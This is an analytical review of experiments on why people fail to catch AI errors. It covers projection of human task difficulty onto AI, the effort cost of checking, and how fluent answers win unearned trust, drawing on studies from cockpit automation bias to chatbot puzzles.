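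Suppose, for illustration, that agents are either able or weak, and that an observer who knows nothing about a particular agent gives each possibility a 50% chance.

| | Able agents fail | Weak agents fail | Chance the agent is able, after one failure | Chance the agent is able, after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 5% | 40% | 11% | 61% |
| Hard task | 50% | 90% | 36% | 83% |

If 100 able and 100 weak agents try the easy task, 45 fail, and only five of those are able. One failure on the easy task therefore lowers the chance that the agent is able from 50% to 5/45, or 11%. On the hard task, 140 fail, and 50 of those are able, so one failure lowers the chance only to 36%.

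There is nothing wrong with this reasoning when the agent is a person. The trouble comes when the observer uses human difficulty to judge a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a user perceives as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. They derive this from a user who has a blurred impression of what is hard for AI and combines it with what they know is hard for people. The more blurred the impression, the closer λ is to 1.

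Suppose an AI system fails one task in five, whether people find the task easy or hard. A user who projects completely, and has just watched it succeed on a hard task, will expect it to fail 11% of easy tasks and 57% of hard ones. That user will check the answers to hard tasks first. If they can only make a fixed number of checks, this does no harm, because a check on either kind of answer finds an error one time in five. But if they decide that answers to easy tasks aren't worth checking at all, they will miss errors they could have caught quickly, since those answers usually take a person the least time to verify. They would miss even more errors if the AI failed more often on easy tasks than on hard ones.

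### Predictions about school mathematics

To find out whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave each problem once to an August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and is now long out of date. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It failed about one problem in five at every level of human difficulty, a pattern that none of the people who took the test showed.

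The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the other person had answered each one correctly. They received a small payment for accuracy. For each percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, predicted success fell by about 0.65 points for people and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest.

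The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly its real success rate. Like the invented user with 50 sums and 50 references, these participants were right on average, but they expected too few errors on problems that people find easy and too many on problems that people find hard.

The slope for ChatGPT is probably gentler partly because of the general belief that machines are good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar slope, 0.35, among the participants who were most optimistic about other people's mathematics. The gentler slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people projected only half as much.

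The researchers also tested how people revise their expectations. Participants made a prediction about one hard problem, learned how ChatGPT or the other person had done on a different problem, and then predicted again. As the model implies, success on a hard problem raised predictions more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one.

For ChatGPT, these effects were much smaller than in the invented example. The researchers estimate that if two problems differ by 50 points in human difficulty, failing the easier one lowers predictions by about four points more than failing the harder one. For successes, the difference is about eight points. So the evidence that people initially use human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance is considerably stronger than the evidence that one silly mistake greatly changes their opinion of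 it.

### Sixty rounds of delegation

If people attribute an AI system's success to general ability, they should tend to use it for everything or for nothing. Someone who sees it beat people at hard problems will conclude that it is more able than people and so should beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove a version of this for a user who projects completely. Such a user never settles on using AI for just one of two kinds of task, even when that would work best, because what they learn from one kind leads them either to use AI for both or to stop using it.

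They tested the idea with two sets of mathematics problems. The AI solved 66% of each set, while people solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder one, so the best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI. For each of 60 problems, 30 from each set, participants chose either the AI or a random person to solve it, then saw whether their pick had succeeded. Then they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

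For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 used a nameless "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group, while 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group made the best choice. Overusing the AI did little harm here, since it would solve an average of 13.2 of the 20 final problems, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

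The 73% calls for some caution because it comes from 58 people and a revised design. Dreyfuss and Raux had already run the experiment with 309 people. In that sample, too, fewer of the black-box group gave the AI everything, but no more of them made the best choice. The researchers concluded that many participants hadn't realised which set was harder for people. They made the reasonable change of labelling the sets "grade school" and "high school", then recruited the smaller sample. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI in general, although the difference in how many gave it everything remained after accounting for initial expectations.

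More than half of the Morgan group still found the best policy. Participants could tell the two kinds of problem apart by coloured borders, and they learned at once whether each answer was right. Someone who uses a chatbot for letters, recipes and tax questions has neither advantage.

### A chatbot with strange mistakes

Projection can also make people too suspicious. Dreyfuss and Raux showed this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. At the time, Dewey answered each question by finding the most similar one in a set with human-vetted answers and displaying its answer. When it went wrong, it gave good advice on a different question.

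The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For 451 participants, the useless answers were fairly reasonable misunderstandings, and for the other 454 they were stranger. For example, if a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, a reasonable misunderstanding might be advice on where to install the seat, and a stranger one might be a discussion of baby food brands. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

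Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than those who saw the reasonable mistakes, and their trust dropped 75% more. When they could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second used it.

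If a person answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, we could reasonably doubt their competence. Dewey gave odd answers because it measured the similarity between texts differently from how a reader would, but most of its answers were good. Judging an AI as if it were a person could also make people too relaxed about other mistakes. If people check more when they trust less, they will check less after an error that a person might have made than after an absurd one, even when both answers are equally useless.

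### From one answer to the next

Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems all belong to one subject, so they can't show how far people generalise from one subject to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

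With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to the first didn't change people's beliefs about whether it would get the second right. This makes sense, because a right answer about a television sitcom is no reason to expect a right answer in arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's beliefs. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, based on the text of the two questions and whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

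They also look rather like Dreyfuss and Raux's model. In one example, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer might well lower them. Likewise, in the invented table, success on an easy task raises the chance that an agent is able from 50% to only 61%, while failure lowers it to 11%.

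These generalisations often failed. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then got a nearly identical question wrong. People who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

#### Why a better model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a more capable model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. The more capable model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who has seen it solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they use it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who recognises that the other model can do only arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers.

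The researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's expectations with the actual answers of eight language models available by early 2024. A model scored higher the better these expectations matched where it succeeded and failed. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. The researchers then made each wrong answer count 99 times as much as a right one, to represent a user who would rely on an answer only if they were at least 99% sure of it. With this weighting, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

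The reversal is slight. When errors carry so much weight, the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt the model's wrong answers. For all eight models, the scores imply that people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4's mistakes were only slightly more likely than Alpaca's to come where people expected success, and GPT-4 made fewer of them. The comparison is also a simulation. Nobody in the study chose which questions to give GPT-4, and the estimated beliefs were based on a single earlier answer, which is much less evidence than a regular user has.

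### Consultants and the jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 skilled consultants at Boston Consulting Group, whose performance in the experiment could affect their bonuses. The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and they first released the results that September. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes their work worse, even if the tasks seem about equally difficult to a person.

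About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by doing 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and wrote answers that graders rated roughly a third better.

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, along with interview notes whose details changed the answer. The researchers had tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material. Without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the training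 helped consultants notice the error.

Supporters of the belief explanation can point out that these consultants had the necessary skill, since most of their colleagues solved the case unaided, and that they had the interview notes in front of them. But they seem to have had no warning that this case was beyond GPT-4's abilities when so much similar work was not.

But Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not report how reliable the consultants expected GPT-4 to be on this case, so the experiment can't show that wrong beliefs caused the mistakes. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished about seven to 11 minutes sooner than the others, who took 38 minutes on average. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation, which fits the effort explanation at least as well. Graders found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent,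 even when they were wrong, as the presentation explanation would predict. The researchers used only one task of this kind, which they chose because GPT-4 would fail it, so the experiment can't separate the three explanations or show how often consultants meet such cases in their ordinary work.

### Human difficulty as a guide to newer models

The models in these experiments are now outdated. People may still judge what is hard for AI by what is hard for humans, but this misleads them only where the two differ. More recent comparisons of AI and human difficulty have had mixed results.

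In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a Japanese quiz question, while GPT-4o often answered "torch". In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on an addition task that economists use because people find it demanding. The models struggled with some visual tasks that people find less demanding, such as counting zeros. A user who assumed that AI struggles with the same tasks as people would have worried about the additions and trusted the counting.

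For everyday reasoning about cause and effect, projection would have been a much better guide. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that 142 people and 46 language models tended to make similar errors. Small changes in wording led both to make mistakes. People got 71% right on average, and the best of the freely downloadable models did about as well.

Dreyfuss and Raux are careful not to call projection irrational. For a user who knows little about an AI system, how a person would do is a natural first guess. The user could instead learn about each kind of task separately from experience, which avoids the false assumption but can take much longer. The more closely AI difficulty matches human difficulty, the less a user loses by projecting.

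### When easy mistakes did no extra damage

The experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not support the researchers' expectation that people would use an AI tool less after it failed at easy tasks than after it failed at hard ones.

In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Participants saw one, three or five errors, which fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, writing their own prompts. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid that price to use the tool, then earned 50 cents if it succeeded. Participants therefore had reason to bid more if they thought the tool was more likely to succeed.

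Seeing more errors led people to bid less, with average bids of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen them on hard ones (25 cents; p = 0.161).

Two results gave weak support for the expected effect. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on hard diagrams did (p = 0.036), although the test looked for an effect in one direction only. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

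The contrast with Dreyfuss and Raux is less stark than it seems, because the experiments differ in several ways.

| | School mathematics | Parenting chatbot | Diagram tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Dreyfuss and Raux | Dreyfuss and Raux | Anthis and colleagues |
| What participants saw | One success or failure on an easy or hard problem | Three useful answers, then two useless ones | Ten attempts with one, three or five errors, then a summary |
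| What they did next | Revised a prediction about one hard problem | Rated accuracy and trust, then chose a link | Bid money to use the tool on eight diagrams |
| Effect of easy or strange errors | Slightly larger fall in predictions | Much larger fall in trust, fewer took the chatbot link | No significant difference in average bids |

One difference is how easily participants could see a pattern in the errors. The diagrams were roughly in order of complexity, with all the errors at one end. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a tool can behave unlike a person without putting people off, as long as they can predict what it will do. For example, people readily use a calculator even though it can't hold a conversation, because they know what it is for. Errors on easy tasks conflict with what people expect, they argue, but a clear pattern can make up for that. They propose testing this with less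 predictable errors.

Bids are also a less sensitive measure than stated beliefs. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents. Two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so the study could have missed an effect of that size from easy errors. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a low bid might also reflect doubts about their own skill.

The larger problem for checking is that the main comparison uses average bids. Someone who learned that the tool fails at simple diagrams but manages complex ones could bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, leaving their average almost unchanged. That person would know which answers to check, but their average might be the same as that of someone who learned nothing about the pattern.

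Both sets of results can be right. People seem to assume at first that AI will struggle with the same tasks humans do, and the parenting study suggests that strange mistakes can drive some users away from a chatbot. But the diagram experiment gives good reason to doubt that errors on easy tasks always put people off more than errors on hard ones, especially when the pattern of errors is easy to see.

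### From expectations to checks

Suppose people applied the checking rule to their predictions about school mathematics and, as before, a missed error wastes an hour, a check takes six minutes, and a check catches four errors in five. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 12.5%. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants thought ChatGPT had about a 10% chance of being wrong on the easiest problems and 35% on the hardest, so they would check the hardest and skip the easiest. ChatGPT was actually wrong about 18% of the time at every level of difficulty, so every answer was worth checking.

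But the participants made these predictions without seeing ChatGPT's answers, whereas someone deciding whether to check an answer can normally see it. People are good at noticing mistakes on tasks they find easy, so a user who expects a chatbot to add two small numbers correctly may still see at a glance that it hasn't. Projection should therefore do the most harm when a task seems easy but nothing in the answer reveals the mistake, as with an invented co-author in a reference.

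People also don't always act on their beliefs. A lawyer working at eleven at night may know that chatbots invent cases and still not look up all 20 citations in a draft.

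## The view that people miss errors because checking takes effort

Looking up 20 citations at three minutes each would take that lawyer an hour. According to the effort explanation, the time required can lead the lawyer to miss errors even if the lawyer's beliefs about chatbots are accurate. If so, better information about where AI fails would change very little, and fewer errors would get through only if checking became quicker or mistakes had worse consequences.

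The best evidence for this view comes from research on automation, in which people followed a faulty aid even though they knew it could be wrong and had reliable instruments in front of them. In experiments with chatbots, people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy was rewarded. But effort doesn't explain everything in those experiments, because access to AI also made people more confident, and they largely stopped saying "I don't know", even though saying it takes no effort.

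### Missed gauges in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in about 67 minutes. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map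 were always accurate.

An omission error meant missing an event that the aid had not announced. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 out of six such events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. A commission error meant following an instruction from the aid that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 out of six such instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

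Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) commented that the gap between the groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong instructions from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 (inferred from the total) |
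| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

A student who obeyed the aid and never looked at the instruments would have scored 88, more than the average student scored without it. Relying on the aid was therefore a fairly good way to get through a demanding job. Checking the aid as well would have been better still, but more work.

Too much faith in the aid can't easily explain these errors. When asked afterwards, students estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right. The true figure was 94% for both. The students thought the aid made about three times as many mistakes as it did, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

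Beliefs still mattered in other ways. Students made more commission errors if they thought that following the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) or that it relieved them of responsibility (0.66). It is unclear whether students who thought the aid was more reliable made more errors. Skitka writes that they made fewer, but the correlations in the accompanying table imply that they made more.

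One result doesn't fit the effort explanation well. Students with the aid reported trying as hard as those without it and finding the task as difficult, and they followed the moving target no more accurately. If they saved effort on the gauges, it isn't clear what they did with it. But the questions about effort were about whether students had tried to improve on every trial, and a student could honestly say yes while looking at the gauges less often.

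In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a co-pilot shared the monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. The co-pilots may have been too busy with the arithmetic, or each person may have left the monitoring to the other.

### Why reliable automation gets little attention

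In their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency mainly as a matter of attention rather than a character flaw. People with several tasks concentrate on the ones they have to do by hand and give the automated one whatever attention is left. They conclude that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

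A reliable aid gives people little reason to look at the instruments, because most looks reveal nothing new. The aid in the cockpit experiment failed 12 times in 67 minutes. The target moved constantly, so a student who looked away from it would soon see the consequences. A heavier workload gives people even less reason to look at the instruments, because each look takes time from something urgent.

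Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in a 1993 experiment with an automated system that monitored a simulated aircraft's engines. People who only had to watch the system were good at catching its failures, but those who also had to steer and manage the fuel caught far fewer, particularly if the system's reliability stayed constant.

People can also look at the right instrument without taking in what it displays, as Parasuraman and Manzey point out. In terms of the checking rule, competing tasks then make a check harder and less likely to find the error. Someone using a chatbot to finish a report by five o'clock is in a similar position, because the unfinished paragraphs attract more attention than a wrong date in a finished one.

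Still, a missed error doesn't prove that someone wasn't paying attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that researchers often attribute such errors to complacency when the cause may be a difficult decision under uncertainty. A radiologist, for example, might look carefully at a faint shadow on a scan, find it hard to judge, and decide it is harmless by giving too much weight to the fact that the software didn't flag it.

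### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The cockpit aid gave instructions without reasons, whereas a chatbot can explain its answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator.

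Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Checking an answer to a puzzle like this takes only some quick addition.

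Participants with access to AI could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached its wrong answers alone. Some participants may have found that it agreed with them. Comparing accuracy gives a better idea of the harm. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong, including puzzles on which they never asked it.

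Shaw and Nave also could not observe how much people thought before they answered. They counted it as surrender whenever a participant saw the chatbot's wrong answer and gave the same one. That would include someone who worked hard on a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot make it too.

#### Time limits

If effort is the main reason people accept wrong answers, they should accept more of them when thinking takes more effort. In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit made thinking harder, lowering the share of right answers on a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

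This counts against a simple effort explanation, though less than it might seem, because asking the chatbot also takes time. Answers that came after the time limit counted as wrong, so the limit made both thinking and asking riskier. Time pressure did make it harder to correct the chatbot. When Shaw and Nave combined the experiments, they found that people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without time pressure. More often, they rejected the chatbot's answer and then got the puzzle wrong.

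#### Rewards and feedback

The third experiment gave the effort explanation more support. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious. Evidently, many people who accept a wrong answer can catch it if they have a reason to try.

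Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Someone who has just learned that the chatbot's last answer was wrong has a better idea of how often it fails, and would check more according to the belief explanation too. Even with both rewards and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

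Differences between people also give some support to both explanations. Across the three experiments, people who enjoy demanding mental work were better at rejecting wrong answers, as the effort explanation predicts. People who did better on a short reasoning test were also better at rejecting wrong answers, but their scores may reflect skill as much as effort. People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, which fits the belief explanation, although they rated their trust only after doing the puzzles.

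Shaw and Nave doubt that people were just saving effort. They think fluent, confident answers seem authoritative, which makes people less inclined to question them. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half its answers were wrong. This supports their view, because people who knowingly skip a check to save time should, if anything, be less sure of the result.

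### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer but don't want to check it can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

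In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult a language model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the last three experiments, half the participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

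| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

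When no money was at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time, and people with it were right 9.2% of the time. So besides turning "I don't know" into wrong answers, the AI must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right.

But Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that its advice would almost always be wrong, and the stored answers in the second experiment were all incorrect. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore doesn't show how much harm an ordinary chatbot does. When the researchers tried some stronger recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. If an AI system is usually right, it is sensible to answer more questions with its help. No one has tested whether people would then stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent.

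An advantage of this design is that the AI gave bad advice, so participants gained nothing by following it. With a reliable AI, it would be hard to tell whether people had stopped thinking or had reasonably decided to take good advice. Participants may still have reasonably expected good advice, since someone who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere might not have known that this one would be wrong about the colour of a uniform.

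Effort can explain why participants might not have looked up the answers elsewhere. A search could take a minute or more and change their pay by at most 20 cents, since a right answer gained ten cents and a wrong one lost ten. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked. But effort is a poor explanation for the fall in "I don't know" answers. Leaving a blank is less work than asking the AI, reading its reply and typing an answer, so people who only wanted to save effort should have left more blanks. More likely, they thought the advice was right. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

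Money made people more careful. When they had to request the advice, those with money at stake did so less often, and they gave more right answers. In the fourth experiment, for example, they requested it for an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without money at stake. But they still declined to answer far too rarely. With ten cents to gain or lose on each question, answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. People with AI in that experiment were right 16% of the time and wrong about 76%, which works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. People without AI would have lost about three cents.

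Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed this weakening. Money made people decline slightly more often, AI made them decline much less often, and the two effects were largely independent. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and people with AI still almost never declined. Since they hadn't asked for the advice, the earlier results can't be due only to people feeling obliged to use advice they requested.

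### How effort and belief combine

Effort alone can explain why busy people miss the failures of a system they know to be fallible, and why people catch more errors when they are rewarded for accuracy. It can't explain why AI made people more confident, or why they gave up the easiest answer available. It also predicts a different pattern of misplaced checks than the belief explanation does. If only effort mattered, people would check whatever is easiest to check, such as a short sum, and skip whatever is hard to check, such as a reference behind a paywall. If two answers were equally easy to check, people would have no reason to check one rather than the other.

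Huang and colleagues combine effort and belief in their mathematical model of a worker with an AI tool. The worker can do a task by hand, hand it to the AI and accept the result, or hand it over and check. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. For a worker who has handed over the task, checking is worth

(1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × [(b + ℓ) × p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] × φ(s) − C<sub>v</sub>(s)

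Here p<sub>a</sub> is the chance that the AI succeeds, and p<sub>w</sub> is the chance that the worker does. The worker gains b from success and loses ℓ from failure. Doing the task by hand costs C<sub>w</sub>. Checking with effort s costs C<sub>v</sub>(s) and finds an existing error with probability φ(s).

Belief affects the first factor, because workers have to rely on what they think p<sub>a</sub> is. Effort counts twice, once for checking and once for redoing the work. As with the checking rule, workers won't check if they are sure the AI is right, however easy checking is, or if they can't find errors, however many they suspect.

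In the basic model, a worker's gain from delegating grows in proportion to how much they delegate, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. Two workers with nearly the same skills may therefore work in completely different ways. A worker who becomes slightly slower at a task may go straight from doing it by hand to accepting the AI's work unchecked.

In the main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure, on the same scale as effort. Huang and colleagues examine what happens when the worker thinks the AI succeeds 70% or 60% of the time instead. The thresholds below follow from their formulas. The middle column is for a worker who is too bad at checking for it to be worthwhile, and the last is for one who hands over the task because doing it by hand would take 2.5 units of effort.

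| Believed success rate of the AI | A poor checker hands over the task if doing it by hand costs more than | The other worker checks only if their most thorough check would catch more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 2.1 units | 24% of errors |
| 65% (correct) | 1.4 units | 26% of errors |
| 70% (too high) | 0.7 units | 29% of errors |

Suppose doing the task by hand takes a poor checker one unit of effort. If they know the AI's true success rate is 65%, they do the task themselves and succeed 75% of the time. If they overrate the AI by five points, at 70%, they hand the task over without checking the answer, and their success rate falls by ten points to 65%.

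Underrating the AI can have the opposite effect. A poor checker for whom the task takes 1.8 units of effort would give it to the AI if they knew its true success rate, but does it by hand if they think the AI succeeds only 60% of the time. This raises their own success rate from 65% to 75%, but takes more effort than they would otherwise think worthwhile. Good checkers are worse off if they avoid the AI for the same reason, because they could have used it and corrected its mistakes. Huang and colleagues find that low expectations reduce both the benefits and the harms of AI.

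Workers who are short of time may not check the AI's work even if their beliefs about it are accurate. When Huang and colleagues add a limit on time or attention, some workers who would prefer to do the task by hand no longer can. Those who are poor at checking accept the AI's work unchecked instead, even though they know exactly how often it fails.

To show how the model could be applied to real data, Huang and colleagues used the records of one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's output, while the AI alone got 14. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case. According to the model, this clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The calculation describes one person, and a difference of two cases could easily be chance, but the clinician saved time without clearly becoming more accurate.

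In the model, a worker decides how much to check based on a general belief about the AI, so the model leaves out the effect of the answer itself. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the chatbot gave a confident explanation with its wrong answers, which could have made people think an error was less likely, however easy the answer was to check.

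## The view that fluent and polished answers escape checking

How people write has always been some guide to what they know. Someone who doesn't understand pensions will usually write about them vaguely or contradict themselves, and non-expert readers can often notice. A chatbot can write just as clearly and logically when it is wrong as when it is right. According to the presentation explanation, users still treat good prose as a sign of knowledge, so they see no need to check a wrong answer that reads well.

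This could happen even to people whose general beliefs about AI are accurate. A student who knows that chatbots invent references may still accept one because it has plausible authors, a familiar journal and page numbers. In the checking rule, the student might put p at 20% for references in general but at 2% for this one. Presentation can also make people overestimate d if they read a smooth answer, notice nothing wrong and think they have checked it.

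*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people who mainly used a chatbot felt more confident even when they did badly. Several said they considered it more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". The paper also describes a study in which people trusted an AI financial adviser with an extroverted manner more, although its guidance was worse.

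There is good experimental evidence that presentation affects how much people believe an answer, but much weaker evidence that it affects whether they check the answer.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. They compared the readers' confidence with the model's own, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence from the probability it assigned to each option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

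In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high school to professional exam level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 50% sure of another 20, of which 10 are right. The reader is 30 points too confident about the first group and exactly right about the second, so the calibration error is 15 points, or 0.15. Discrimination is the chance that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong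 one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

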